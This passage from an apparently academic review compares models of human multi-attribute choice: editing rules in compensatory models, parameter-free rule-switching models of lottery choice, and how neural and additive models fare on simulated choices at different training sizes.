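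The model adds up the edited values, so it is still compensatory in general. An editing rule that levels off works like the bounded function for output, and can protect a priority if the edited values of the other features never add up to one step on the first feature. The comparisons cannot show whether a learned curve stays flat beyond the largest value in the data. Cousins and colleagues mention an alternative second stage, a priority rule that chooses by the most prominent feature on which the edited values differ, but they did not use it in the models they tested.

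Two models of choices between lotteries do not use attribute weights. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) treats people as switching among twelve fixed rules, each of which selects one lottery, or neither if its comparison gives no strict ranking. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses eight rules, including two for people who look at only one of the options. None of the rules has a parameter to estimate, so the tested range cannot distort an exchange rate inside a rule. It could still affect the forecast if people switch to different rules when the stakes grow.

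Flexible machine learning models do not need a list of rules, but which one predicts best depends on the amount of data. Cao and colleagues simulated people who compared attributes in order of importance and ignored differences below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 300 training choices, a neural network that processes both options in the same way predicted new choices best. With 10 to 100, an additive model with a separate curve for each attribute did better, even though the simulated people did not add attributes together. The test choices came from the same range as the training choices, so the best model at each sample size might not be the best at predicting choices with larger trade-offs.
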